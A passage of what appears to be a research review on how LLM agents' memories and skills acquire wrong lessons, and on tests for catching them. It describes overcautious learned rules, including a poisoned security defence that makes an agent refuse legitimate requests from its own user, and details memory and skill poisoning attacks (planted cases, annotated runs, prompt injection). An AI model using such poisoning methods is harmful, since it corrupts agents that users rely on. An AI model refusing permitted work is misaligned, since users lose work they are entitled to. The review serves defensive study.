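If an agent has 10 wrong memories and 90 correct ones, with b = 0.8 and T = 0.5, each correct memory has a weight of e², or about 7.39, for a total of about 665. Without grade inflation, each wrong memory has a weight of 1, so wrong memories make up 10/675, or 1.5%, of retrievals. Inflation raises the weight of each wrong memory to e^1.6, or about 4.95, and their share to 49.5/714.5, or 6.9%, so the retrieval factor is about 4.7.

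Even so, 6.9% is less than the 10% that wrong ones would get if the system ignored grades and retrieved memories at random. In this example, inflated grades are much worse than uninflated ones but still better than no grades.

The trust factor is the weight the agent gives a memory graded b divided by the weight it gives one graded 0. If the agent gives a memory graded 0.8 twice as much weight as one graded 0, the trust factor is 2. Together, the two factors would multiply the influence of wrong memories by about 9.4.

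Asadolahi and colleagues then tested an agent on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that require database queries. This agent retrieved the four most similar past questions regardless of their grades, so only the trust factor applied. It saw each memory's grade and could rely more on memories marked correct. Memory helped a little despite the inflated grades. The self-graded agent answered 54.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.4% without memory.

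Correcting the grades with a program helped more. Without consulting any right answers, the program lowered a stored query's grade if the query had crashed, returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or searched for a name that did not appear in the question. About 90% of the queries it marked down were wrong. Accuracy rose to 56.9%, with gains of 1.9 and 3.9 points over the self-graded agent in two runs. Having a stronger model regrade the memories seems less promising. In the test with factual questions, the strongest regrader improved the grades only slightly because it tended to make the same mistakes. Checking the answers against retrieved documents improved the grades a great deal.

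The BIRD results are good evidence that inflated grades reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that the errors compound. In the agent's memory bank, 42% of the trusted memories were wrong. The researchers' model of the feedback loop predicts 45%, or only 28% without feedback. But they got 28% by assuming that an agent whose retrieved memories are all correct makes errors on 32% of questions, while the agent with no memory made errors on 47.6%. The self-grader passed 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If it graded the no-memory agent's answers at those rates, about 43% of the trusted memories would be wrong even without feedback. The widening gap that Xiong and colleagues found is better evidence of compounding.

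### One answer takes over

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied the feedback loop in isolation. They invented a company with a financial figure and put ten records of that figure in a store, nine of them with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, a program drew eight records at random, a model used them to answer a question about the figure, and the program added the answer to the store without deleting anything.

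Of 220 runs with five fairly small models, 173 ended with nearly all the records false, 39 with nearly all true, and eight in between. A small early difference could lead to opposite outcomes, as it did in two runs with the same model. In both, the model first saw seven false records and one true one. In one run it happened to answer with the true figure, and went on to do so 148 times out of 150. In the other it gave the false figure and never gave the true one.

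The model had no way to determine which figure was true, and trusting seven records over one is normally sensible. But most of the records soon come from the model itself. A hundred copies of one early answer are no better evidence than the answer alone, yet the model gives them more weight. This is close to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

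Larger models did no better. False figures became dominant in 85% of runs with leading models, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Knowing the subject helped somewhat. In a version with real facts, when every retrieved record was false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

Early corrections were the most effective. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 of the 150 answers with the true figure. False figures took over in 20% of runs when the corrections came first, 33% when they were evenly spread and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% without corrections. Each condition had only 15 runs, but the conditions ranked the same in a repeat with 220 runs each. Storing only answers that agreed with the majority made things worse, because the majority answer was often false.

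Records that each hold a single figure are much simpler than lessons about causes, and the results depend on how the system retrieves the records. When one starting record in ten was false, retrieving by similarity instead of at random lowered the takeover rate by 50 percentage points. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to real memory banks. But the spread of the Haversine formula looks like the same process, and ReasoningBank also adds lessons without deleting any.

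A bad lesson may come back after it is removed. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a possible process called error reproduction. When an agent follows a wrong rule, its runs contain the actions the rule recommended. A writer that reads those runs may infer the same rule again, even if it never sees the original rule.

A lesson can also preserve an error when it is based on the wrong explanation for a failure. In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an airline's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. The system rejects the payment, and the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. Its lesson changes the order but still recommends paying with the certificates.

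Such errors may help explain why failures often recur. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports that in a sequence of 500 tasks, 115 of an agent's 142 failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure, even though the agent had been adding lessons in between. The lessons may still have prevented some failures.

### Lessons that prevent their own refutation

Some wrong lessons persist because the agent follows them. Suppose the invoice agent stores "Never use the download button on supplier websites. Email the supplier instead." If the button failed because of a brief outage, clicking it again later would refute the lesson, but the agent never does. Calculating ΔP for the button requires success rates with and without it, and every later run adds data only on tasks done without it. The lesson seems to work because the suppliers reply and the tasks pass.

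Advice to always do something can have the same flaw, since an agent that always waits never learns that waiting is unnecessary. But if the advice is harmful, following it leads to repeated failures that appear in the record. When an agent wrongly avoids a good option, the only sign may be that its results are worse than they could have been.

In Nakayashiki's sample case, the better of two tools succeeds 84% of the time and the other 60%. If a writer turned one in ten of the better tool's failures into a "never use this" lesson, half of the agents would give up that tool within about 43 runs. The other tool fails more often, so the writer might eventually forbid it too, and the agent would then have to choose between two forbidden tools.

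Prohibitions can still be valuable. Allard and colleagues think that ruling out bad strategies is why failure lessons helped so much with search. When a written rule forbids an action, as with the travel certificates, the agent has no reason to test it. The risk comes from prohibitions that a writer inferred from one or two failures.

Agents sometimes repeat actions that have failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models repeated a failed tool call word for word in 19% of cases once the failed call was in their context, compared with 0% before. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in context. A lesson that quotes a forbidden action might therefore make a small model more likely to take it, although the experiment tested failed calls, not lessons.

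Sentry partly avoids the problem of untested prohibitions, because the agent keeps trying an action and sees the failure lesson only when something goes wrong. An agent could also ignore a prohibition occasionally. If it used the forbidden tool in one run out of 20, and that tool really was 24 percentage points worse, its overall success rate would fall by only 1.2 points. Such trials make sense for a download button, but not for a lesson such as "never submit the payment twice", where a single trial could do more harm than the lesson will ever prevent.

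## Misleading experience planted by others

Most of the wrong lessons described so far arose by accident. Someone who controls part of what an agent experiences can also cause them deliberately, and may not need to lie. Suppose waiting before a click makes no difference, and downloads succeed in 60 of 100 runs with waiting and 60 of 100 without it. If someone shows the agent only ten successes with waiting and ten failures without it, ΔP in that sample is 1, even though every run is genuine.

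Kelley's three comparisons are a convenient way to sort such manipulations. Exaggerated stakes need a separate category because they change how serious a mistake seems but not its apparent cause.

| What the manipulation distorts | What the invoice agent might see | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | Several suppliers that accept only emailed requests | Most suppliers have a working download button |
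| Consistency | Ten successful downloads, all after rereading the page | Downloads succeed as often without rereading |
| Consensus | Five reports that blame the website | All five reports have the same source |
| Stakes | A story in which a missing invoice ruins the company | Such disasters almost never happen |

None of the researchers below designed their experiments around these cues, and some of the experiments involve more than one.

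### An unusual case presented as typical

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, planted cases in an agent's ordinary conversations with users, ten for each kind of task. They had no access to the agent's memory or instructions. In most cases, the usual approach led to disaster because of an unusual circumstance. For example, the agent booked a beach holiday in Miami and a hurricane then grounded all flights. The agent read the cases, wrote a rule based on them and applied it to normal tasks.

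The agent concluded from the travel cases that it must check the weather before any booking. When a user later asked for a flight to an indoor business meeting in Chicago, it looked up the forecast first. It concluded from the medical cases that it should favour the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences. It then saw that a patient's symptoms fitted both dengue fever and chikungunya, and wrongly chose dengue because it was more dangerous.

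The table shows the agents' accuracy after they had learned from ordinary experience or from the planted cases.

| Tasks | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, planted | GPT-5.4, ordinary | GPT-5.4, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 91.4% | 40.3% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| Medical questions | 87.1% | 42.9% | 93.1% | 69.4% |
| Tool use | 98.3% | 86.8% | 100% | 96.5% |

GPT-4o scored 82.6% in mathematics with no memory, so the planted cases were far worse than no experience. Tool-use scores fell much less, probably because an unnecessary weather check seldom prevents a booking, but both agents took more than twice as many steps. The large drop in mathematics is the hardest result to interpret, because the paper includes the rules the agents wrote for medicine and travel but not for mathematics.

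Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable, and GPT-4o was misled more often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the harmful rule less often. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 provides only weak evidence about capability, because GPT-5.4 ran in a different agent program and was more resistant on medical questions.

These agents were misled partly by falsehoods. Eight of the ten cases described failures, and the disasters were hypothetical: no hurricane had stranded anyone in Miami. Each story still supports a sensible conclusion about its own circumstances. In the Miami story, for example, checking the forecast would have helped. The agent goes wrong by extending that conclusion to bookings in general.

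Ordinary cases made this mistake less likely. Planted cases had the greatest effect when they were all the agent read before writing its rule, and little effect when they were a small share of what it read. This fits the explanation that the agent lacked information about what was distinctive. The largest falls in accuracy therefore probably overstate the risk to an agent that learns mostly from normal work.

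In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) report a case from November 2026 in which the misleading experience was a real attack. They studied SED, a defence that reads an agent's runs, decides whether the agent did something harmful, and writes security rules for later runs. In a simulated workplace chat, the agent read a text containing a hidden instruction (a prompt injection) to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged the run harmful. But SED wrote a rule so broad that the agent began refusing to add people even when its own user asked.

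Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone. Afterwards it completed 18 of 50, then 26 of 50 in a second batch. It did as well as before on unrelated tasks, and the original attack failed in all 60 later attempts. A single attack was enough, and further attacks did not broaden the rule. Later ordinary use raised the success rate only to 60–65%. The effect also appeared with a second model but was weaker and varied more.

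The harmful run combined a membership change with a request that did not come from the user. One run cannot show which of these made it harmful. SED would have needed to compare the attack with a legitimate request to add someone. Noor and Jiang also saw SED mistake harmless actions for attacks and write restrictive rules from them with no attacker involved, but they did not measure how often this happened.

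### Repeated successes

In *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), an attacker could choose which successful runs an agent learned from and attach notes to them, but could not alter the runs themselves. The agent turned 15 of these runs into a skill, and all 15 contained a shortcut that happened to work. In one set of tasks, the shortcut was to judge that two sentences meant the same thing if they contained the same words. This works for sentences that differ only in date format, but fails for "Anna paid Ben" and "Ben paid Anna".

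The damage depended heavily on whether the agent loaded the skill for every task or only when the skill seemed relevant. Accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell from 78.6% to 3.8% in the first system and from 80.0% to 57.6% in the second. On programming tasks, accuracy fell from 53.6% to 36.0% in the first and to 44.0% in the second.

Zhang and colleagues also measure how often previously correct answers became wrong in the way the shortcut predicts. The highest rate, their headline figure of 95.7%, came from the paraphrase tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-5.5, the rates ranged from 17% to 52%. More successes raised the rate. In the setting that produced the 95.7%, it was 23.5% after five runs and 73.5% after ten.

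But repetition alone was not enough. Each run also came with a note that credited the shortcut with the success. The notes' effect is clearest in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the shortcut was to accept a sentence if its words appeared in a row in the other one. ("The lawyer beside the judge slept" contains "the judge slept" but does not imply it.) With the system that retrieves relevant skills, accuracy was 94% without an attack, 24% with the annotated runs and 96% with the same runs without their notes. The test used only sentences for which the shortcut fails, so the 24% shows how readily the agent used the shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm it would do on an ordinary mix of sentences.

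In the programming tasks, removing the notes raised accuracy only from 44.0% to 45.2%, or one more correct answer out of 84. That was still below the 53.6% without an attack, so genuine successes may have been enough to mislead the agent.

The notes probably mattered elsewhere because a record of successes contains no runs in which the agent did without the shortcut, and the notes filled this gap with a claim about what would have happened in such runs. When Zhang and colleagues removed only that claim from the test of whether one sentence follows from another, the rate of predicted errors dropped from 73.7% to 1.0% with one system and from 71.1% to 34.0% with the other. So much of the deception lay in the causal explanation that accompanied the real runs.

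### Apparent agreement

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after several others, who were secretly working with him, had all given the same wrong answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) adapted this experiment for six current models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading a false statement that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

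When both words were ones the model had often written itself, one participant raised the model's use of the less popular word by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49, with most of the increase coming from the first five. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Use of words the model had never written rose by 30 points if they were close in meaning to its favourite word, but did not rise if they were far from it in meaning.

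This experiment measures agreement about words, not causal judgement. Several words can fit the same blank, so following other people's choices may be reasonable. Nobody seems to have tested whether models treat causes the same way. If they do, false agreement would matter most when several explanations are plausible. For example, the invoice agent might blame a slow website after reading five reports of one, but it would not blame a full moon on the same evidence.

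Agreement is good evidence only when the sources reached their conclusions separately. A memory bank can hide a shared origin, because one planted item can produce others. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text through 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks, using five memory systems. The text was an instruction, such as to recommend a particular hotel, so the study does not test misleading experience directly. But an agent that obeyed could store its own action as a new memory. In one version, another model had revised the text to make its influence last. When the agent retrieved any of the planted material in a later task, it retrieved both the original and a newer memory based on it 20% to 53% of the time, depending on the memory system.

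Yang and colleagues suggest that several such memories can make an instruction look like established practice, but they did not test whether the duplication itself made agents more likely to obey. Their suggestion is plausible, especially since Chen and colleagues found that a model's own repeated answers can come to dominate a store of records.

In sequences that mixed different kinds of task, the planted instruction's influence declined with distance for four of the five memory systems. When the agents began with about 50 harmless conversations in memory, they followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Ordinary experience seems to have weakened the effect of the planted text, much as it did in the study by Wang and colleagues.

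### Exaggerated stakes

Unusual cases did little harm in that study until Wang and colleagues added severe consequences. The table shows the share of questions that GPT-4o got wrong because of the planted cases.

| What the cases contained | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| The problem and a solution | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| The same, plus a severe consequence | 59.1% | 52.0% |

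Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equally large gains, but their experiment does not isolate that cause. The hurricane text describes a severe loss and also explains it by stating that the agent had failed to check the weather, so either the loss or the explanation could account for the increase. A test that separated the two would keep the explanation and make the outcome mild, with the user only getting wet. They report no such comparison.

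The instructions to the writer are another possible cause, because they cast it as a safety analyst reading incident records, which would encourage cautious rules whatever the model's attitude to losses. Loss aversion is an assumption here, based on earlier research that the paper cites, and the paper's appendix says the analysis does not require a fixed trait of this kind. The results of Zhang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that loss aversion is the explanation. Their notes described no disasters, but taking them away removed most of the effect in two of three sets of tasks.

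Zhang and colleagues also adapted Wang and colleagues' method to their own tasks, where it caused the predicted errors in at most 20.5% of the answers that had been correct. However, the adapted setup relied on successful runs, while most of the original cases were failures.

Taking severe outcomes seriously is often right. If a weather check costs ten cents and can prevent a $3,000 loss, it saves money overall as long as it prevents that loss more than once in 30,000 bookings. A storm could also ground the flight to Chicago, even though the meeting was indoors. The extra check is therefore not clearly a mistake, though Wang and colleagues count it as damage. The medical rule is a much clearer error, because the agent gave the most dangerous diagnosis when it was asked for the most likely one.

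### Resisting an instruction and resisting an experience

If a stranger plants an instruction such as "always use this tool", an agent can compare it with what its user asked for and ignore it. A misleading experience may contain no instruction to ignore. The agent draws the conclusion itself when it writes its lessons, and later reads it as one of its own, often without the runs behind it. To resist, the agent has to notice which cases the experience leaves out.

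Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 showed this gap in Nakayashiki's experiment, although their misleading lessons came from chance failures, not an attacker. The memory experiments by Yang and colleagues also show that an agent's first reaction does not always predict its later behavior. With the revised text, agents using any of the five memory systems followed the planted instruction more often in later tasks than in the session where they first read it. With Graphiti, they followed it 9.3% of the time in later tasks and 4.3% in the first session. With the original text, the rate was higher in the first session.

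One possible reason is that models trust their own lessons more than text from outside. Wang and colleagues found that the planted cases misled GPT-4o on 59% of mathematics questions when it first wrote a rule from them, but on 47% when it saw only the cases. The difference fits this explanation, but it could also arise because a short rule leaves out the details that would show how unusual the cases were.

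Ignoring hidden instructions can still protect an agent. When Noor and Jiang tried their attack on three other models, the models ignored the hidden instruction, so SED had no harmful run to learn from. SED's judge also relied on what the agent had actually done, and false reports of harm in the text it read did not fool it in any of ten attempts. An agent that ignores instructions from strangers is therefore safe from a planted experience that begins with obeying one, but not from a story about a hurricane, which contains no improper request.

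## Ways to test a lesson before it is kept

If developers ran an agent on ordinary bookings with and without the lesson from the hurricane story, they would see that the lesson added steps and seldom helped. The same test would work just as well on a lesson that came from bad luck or a poor explanation. Some systems skip this test. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes SkillX, which accepts new skills without measuring whether they improve performance, and another method that saves any new document that isn't empty or identical to the old one. Other systems test what they store, but they make different comparisons, so they catch different mistakes.

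### Going back to the suspected step

To test the claim that a click failed because the page had not loaded, someone could return to the moment before the click, wait, and click again. *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. At regular intervals, and whenever a run fails, the agent names a step that went wrong and writes a short note about what to do instead. The program resets the environment, repeats the original actions up to that step, and has the agent choose again with the note in its context. The new attempt can lead to further notes and branches.

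The system then trains the model to choose the revised action without seeing the note. The lesson ends up in the model's weights rather than in a written record that someone could inspect or delete.

On programming problems, this branching search found a correct solution more often than independent attempts or repeated revision with the same budget. Training on the results also helped. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a small Qwen model solved 70.7% of puzzles on the first attempt after extended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It solved 78.7% when the researchers alternated that training with rounds of replay, although the replay rounds also gave it some extra training.

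These gains don't show that the notes were right about what went wrong. The training objective uses the revised action whether or not the new branch succeeded, and a branch can succeed by luck, just as a retry can after a useless reflection. A proper test would run several continuations with and without the change, as in Shah's replay method. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that exact replay may be impractical in environments that are highly random or hard to restore.

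### Comparing different agents

*Beyond Self-Reflection* proposes Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), in which two agents that use different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four runs and suggests lessons, stating when each one applies. The first two models then review every suggestion separately, and the system stores only the lessons that both approve.

This is meant to keep out lessons that recommend the agent's own mistake, like the advice to keep paying with travel certificates. On customer-service tasks for a shop, people found this fault in 5% of the lessons stored by EDV, 11% of those from a version of ReasoningBank that compares four runs by a single model, and 22% of those from an agent that reflected on one run. On tasks not used to build the memory, average success across three customer-service settings was 85.1% with EDV, 81.1% with that version of ReasoningBank,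 and 76.4% without memory.

The table shows what the reviewers did with a fixed set of suggestions, 80% of which were correct according to human labels.

| Who had to approve | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected | Share of kept lessons that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer A | 90% | 60% | 90.0% |
| Reviewer B | 88% | 68% | 91.7% |
| Both | 82% | 88% | 96.5% |

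A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Reviewer A let through 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B let through 32%. Both would approve about 13% of the wrong lessons (0.40 × 0.32) if their errors were unrelated, and 32% if A also made every error that B made. Both approved 12%, so these two models showed no sign of sharing errors more often than chance on this set. But the paper doesn't report how many lessons the set contained, and other pairs of models may share more errors.

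Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they read the same runs. Suppose the supplier has not issued the March invoice, and all four runs end with "element not found". Four failures by different agents suggest, by Kelley's consensus cue, that the cause lies in the site or the task. But if nobody checked the list of invoices, both reviewers might approve a lesson about slow pages, and their agreement would add little evidence for it. EDV never runs the agent again to test a suggestion.

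The paper includes such a test for lessons that people had already identified as bad. In new tasks where the agent retrieved one of these lessons, it succeeded in 40% of runs with the lesson, 55% with the lesson removed and 65% with a corrected version. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so the 15-point gain from removing the lesson could be due to chance, but the 25-point gain from correcting it is fairly convincing. With the lesson removed, the agent still made the targeted mistake in 30% of runs, so the lesson was not the only cause of that mistake.

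Building the memory took 85% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than reflecting on single runs. The review stage accounted for only a small part of the increase and raised success on the shop tasks from 87.1% to 88.6%. Using three different models instead of one gave a similar gain. Both gains are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

### Checking a lesson against other tasks

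*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats a skill as a claim that other runs can refute. Each skill states when it applies and gives criteria for a run that follows it, such as required steps, forbidden actions and conditions that should hold afterwards. A program scores each run against the criteria of the skills that apply. The run passes if it meets at least 70% of the criteria by weight and breaks none of the strict ones.

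The system then compares this verdict with the outcome. A run that met the criteria but failed suggests they are too loose, and a run that broke them but succeeded suggests they are too strict. If the invoice agent's lesson required a five-second wait, every download that succeeded without one would be evidence against the lesson.

The system checks each revision a model proposes against stored runs and rejects any that predicts their outcomes less well. The check needs no new runs. The system made 46 revisions without the check, nine of which worsened at least one measure of accuracy, and ten with it, none of which worsened any. Success on the household tasks in ALFWorld was 75.0% without the check and 95.3% with it.

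That 20-point gap probably overstates the value of the check, because Skill-V also trains the model's weights and each version was trained separately. A cleaner comparison kept the final model fixed and changed only its skills. The model succeeded on 78.6% of tasks without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. Even the 6-point gain from the initial library to the final one may be slightly overstated, since the model had trained alongside the final library.

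Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't show that a skill caused a success or failure. In the earlier example of the useless rereading step, the agent reread the page mostly on easy tasks. A criterion that required rereading would match 30 of the 48 successes and reject 22 of the 32 failures. Its average accuracy on the two groups would be about 66%, compared with 50% for a criterion unrelated to success. Checking it against more runs of the same kind would strengthen the apparent case for rereading, even though the step has no effect.

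### Running the same tasks with and without the lesson

In the rereading example, a developer could find the mistake by running the same tasks with and without the lesson. Task difficulty would then be the same on both sides. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGen*, use this comparison to choose between versions of a skill. They count repairs, where the agent fails without the skill and succeeds with it, and regressions, where the reverse happens:

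net effect = (repairs − regressions) / number of tasks

A skill with 18 repairs and 8 regressions on 100 tasks has a net effect of 10 percentage points. SkillGen revises the skill over several rounds based on its repairs, regressions and remaining failures, then selects the version with the largest net effect. On new tasks, the selected skills raised average accuracy for all eight models tested, by 3.3 to 10.1 points.

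Repairs alone are poor evidence that a skill helps. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time on every task and a skill changes nothing, 100 pairs of runs without and with the skill will still produce about 24 repairs (failure, then success) and 24 regressions (success, then failure). The best score from several rounds also tends to be too high, because SkillGen revises the skill on the same tasks it uses to score it. The paper notes that the estimate is unbiased only for a skill chosen in advance, so the results to rely on are those from new tasks.

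A test should count regressions because they are common. *The Regression Tax* (2026) found 553 cases in which skills turned a failure into a success and 324 in which they did the opposite, cancelling 59% of the gains. Some regressions occurred because a skill's description was in the context, even though the agent never opened the skill. For a fair test, the runs without the skill must therefore leave out its description too.

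### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a lesson raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 70%, and chance alone decides which runs succeed. In a pair of runs on the same task, the probability of a repair is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and that of a regression is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If a repair counts as +1, a regression as −1 and anything else as 0, the average is 0.10 and the variance is 0.28 + 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.45. The standard error of the average after n pairs is √(0.45/n).

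With 20 pairs, the standard error is 15 percentage points, which is larger than the effect. A common standard for an experiment is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To meet it, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, so

n = 2.8² × 0.45 / 0.10² ≈ 353 pairs

Testing one lesson this way therefore takes 706 runs. Fewer are enough if the agent reliably passes or reliably fails most of the tasks, because those tasks give the same result both times and add no noise. The table shows three ways to get the same 10-point gain.

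| Repairs | Regressions | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 18% | 353 |
| 15% | 5% | 149 |
| 10% | 0% | 71 |

Many systems use a much weaker rule and keep any change that raises the score, however slightly. In the first case, with 20 pairs, that rule would reject the good lesson about 31% of the time, and about 44% of the time it would accept a lesson that had no effect. More runs would make such chance gains smaller, as in the robot experiment by Wei and colleagues.

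The choice of tasks matters as much as the number. If the lesson helps only on slow websites and a fifth of the tasks involve one, its overall effect is 2 points, and detecting that would take more than 9,000 pairs. *SkillMaster* (2026) avoids this problem by testing a skill on tasks with similar requirements. It rewards the model that wrote the skill if tasks that used to fail become more likely to succeed, or if tasks that already succeeded take fewer steps. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) narrows the test to a single question, on which it compares the old and new versions of a skill. Tests this narrow take little compute, but they can't detect the harm an over-generalised lesson does on other tasks.

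### A higher score is not a correct explanation

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) shows how much a skill can improve with this kind of testing. One model reads batches of runs and proposes a limited number of edits to a skill document. The system tries the new version on separate tasks, keeps it only if the score rises, and shows rejected edits to the model so that it doesn't propose them again. The final score comes from a third set of tasks. With GPT-5.5, success on spreadsheet tasks rose from 41.8% to 80.7%, a gain too large to be luck. The final documents resulted from only one to four accepted edits.

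In the same experiments, some skills used without a test lowered scores, though they presumably looked sensible to whoever wrote them. A skill that a model wrote in one go lowered GPT-5.4's score on questions about office documents from 50.0% to 20.4%. A skill written by people lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on household tasks from 73.1% to 56.7%.

But a skill can pass the test for reasons that have little to do with its explanation. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), an 18-word skill raised scores on a set of reading questions by 66.2 points. The scoring required an exact match, and the skill got the model to answer briefly instead of in full sentences. In a harness that already required short answers, the gain was 2.2 points. The skill helped in the first setting but had not made the model better at reading.

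An average can also hide opposite effects. In the same paper, a skill for mathematics questions had an overall effect near zero, but it raised the score by 6.6 points on 53 questions that had a recurring correct answer option and lowered it by 4.9 on the other 71. The skill may simply have made the model favour that option.

The test checks only whether the score went up, so its result also depends on what counts as success. To study unsafe skills, *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) ran SkillOpt with a judge that counted completing a harmful task as a success. The paper points out that an edit could then become permanent because it made the agent better at causing harm.

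### Deciding whether the lesson was at fault

When a run fails even though the agent had a lesson, the lesson may not be to blame. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSkill*, sort failures before they revise anything. Their agents write proofs that a program does what its specification requires, and a separate tool checks each proof. A model assigns every failure to one of four categories:

- The program or its specification makes the proof impossible.
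- The proof is reasonable, but the checking tool cannot complete it.
- The skill contains the right guidance, but the agent did not follow it.
- The skill lacks knowledge that the task requires.

VeriSkill discards failures in the first two categories, whose causes lie outside the agent and the skill, and revises the skill in response to the other two. Revising it for the third category is debatable, and the paper itself lists an agent's failure to follow guidance among the causes that a revision may not fix. Clearer wording might help, but if the agent just made a mistake, a longer skill could make the problem worse.

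The model makes these judgements with access to a correct solution that a person has checked, which an agent in ordinary use would seldom have. VeriSkill also tests each revision, first on the failures that prompted it, then on other failures of the same kind, and finally on a separate validation set. The last test matters most because the earlier ones use tasks that had already failed, and some of those would succeed on a second try whatever the revision.

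Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForge*, rely more on a model's opinion. Their agent sees a short catalogue of skills and has to call one by name to read it, so the system knows exactly when the agent used it. A program tracks how often runs succeed after each skill is called, and gives the skill a score:

score = (1 − success rate) × (1 − 0.5^(uses/20))

A high score means the agent has used the skill often, with poor results. A model then reads some of those runs and their outcomes, and labels the skill's role in each run as causal, incidental or harmful. A model then uses these labels, in response to a second prompt, to decide whether to keep or revise the skill.

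Such a label is itself an attribution, which the model makes from one run whose outcome it has been given. The label is therefore open to the same errors as the lessons it is meant to check, including outcome bias. Calling a skill harmful implies that the run would have gone better without it, but the model has no run without the skill for comparison. The categories also overlap, since a skill that directly caused a failure would be both causal and harmful. Training on failures with known causes improved ReTAS's verdicts, but SkillForge has no known causes to train on.

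The success rate has a similar problem. One of SkillForge's skills, "Fallback to Best Match", applies when no product in a shop meets every requirement. Suppose it raises success on these difficult searches from 20% to 40%. After 40 uses, its failure rate of 0.6 would be multiplied by 0.75 to give a score of 0.45, and the system would probably review it. A useless skill that the agent called only on easy tasks, where it succeeded 90% of the time, would score 0.075, also after 40 uses.

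Even so, the review seems to help. Without it, a small Qwen model's success rate on household tasks fell from 87.9% to 82.1%, and its score on tasks in a set of simulated apps fell from 44.6% to 39.3%. The researchers did not test whether the labels were correct, so the benefit could come from rewriting skills that had poor results, whatever caused those results. All the work on skills took less than 10% of training time.

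### Storing causes explicitly

A lesson in ordinary prose often leaves out its conditions and the evidence for it. *Causal Reflection with Language Models* (Aryan and Liu, 2025) proposes an agent that stores an explicit causal model instead. The agent predicts the result of each action from the current state, the action, the time and a "perturbation factor", which represents small unobserved influences. When a prediction is wrong by more than a set amount, the agent generates possible explanations, tests them and updates its causal model. The language model only translates the results into words.

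Aryan and Liu report no experiments, and they leave learning the causal model from data to future work. Their algorithm includes the step "Test hypothesis H" but doesn't specify a test. The perturbation factor could also make the model hard to refute. In one version of their formula, it multiplies the expected effect of an action by e^(−δ). If the agent expected a change of 10 and saw a change of 5, setting δ to 0.69 would explain the difference. Unless δ is limited, the agent could excuse many wrong predictions this way.

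In *CauProphet*, Wu and Lu (2026) built and tested a system that stores causes and effects in a graph, along with the conditions and time scale for each link. For a new task, the agent retrieves relevant links, checks whether their conditions hold and combines them with current evidence. If several explanations fit, a tool compares them and suggests observations that could tell them apart. The invoice agent needed something close to this while it could still check whether the list included March.

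CauProphet gives each link a probability based on the claims for and against it:

L = starting value + total weight of supporting claims − total weight of opposing claims

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

With a starting value of 0, three supporting claims and one opposing claim, each with a weight of 1, L is 2 and the probability is 88%. The formula assumes that the claims are independent. If all three supporting claims came from one mistaken reading that the agent repeated, they should count as one, and the probability would be 50%. The weights depend on how confident the model is in each claim, so the probability is only as reliable as the model's judgement. The agent follows only links with L above zero, so it may have little chance to discover that it wrongly rejected a link.

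In one test, agents wrote formulas to predict which shares would do best the next day, and received feedback after each of several half-year periods. CauProphet's predictions had an average correlation of 0.051 with the actual rankings, compared with 0.041 for an agent with ordinary text memory. CauProphet found that a rule about trading volume worked differently in different periods, and added this to its stored explanation. But the text-memory agent did slightly better in the half of the study that used only trading volume. In another test, with 24 forecasting questions, CauProphet's favoured answer was correct 28.6% of the time before the events were resolved, compared with 21.3% for a basic agent. By the final day, both had the right answer to the same number of questions.

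These tests measure whether the agent makes better predictions, which it could do even with some false links in its graph. Wu and Lu also tested the agent on data from three simulated systems with known causes. It estimated effects more accurately than the other agents and always got the direction of the effects right. But the researchers supplied that data. None of these tests shows how many of the causal links the agent stored from its own experience were true.

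### How much checking is worthwhile

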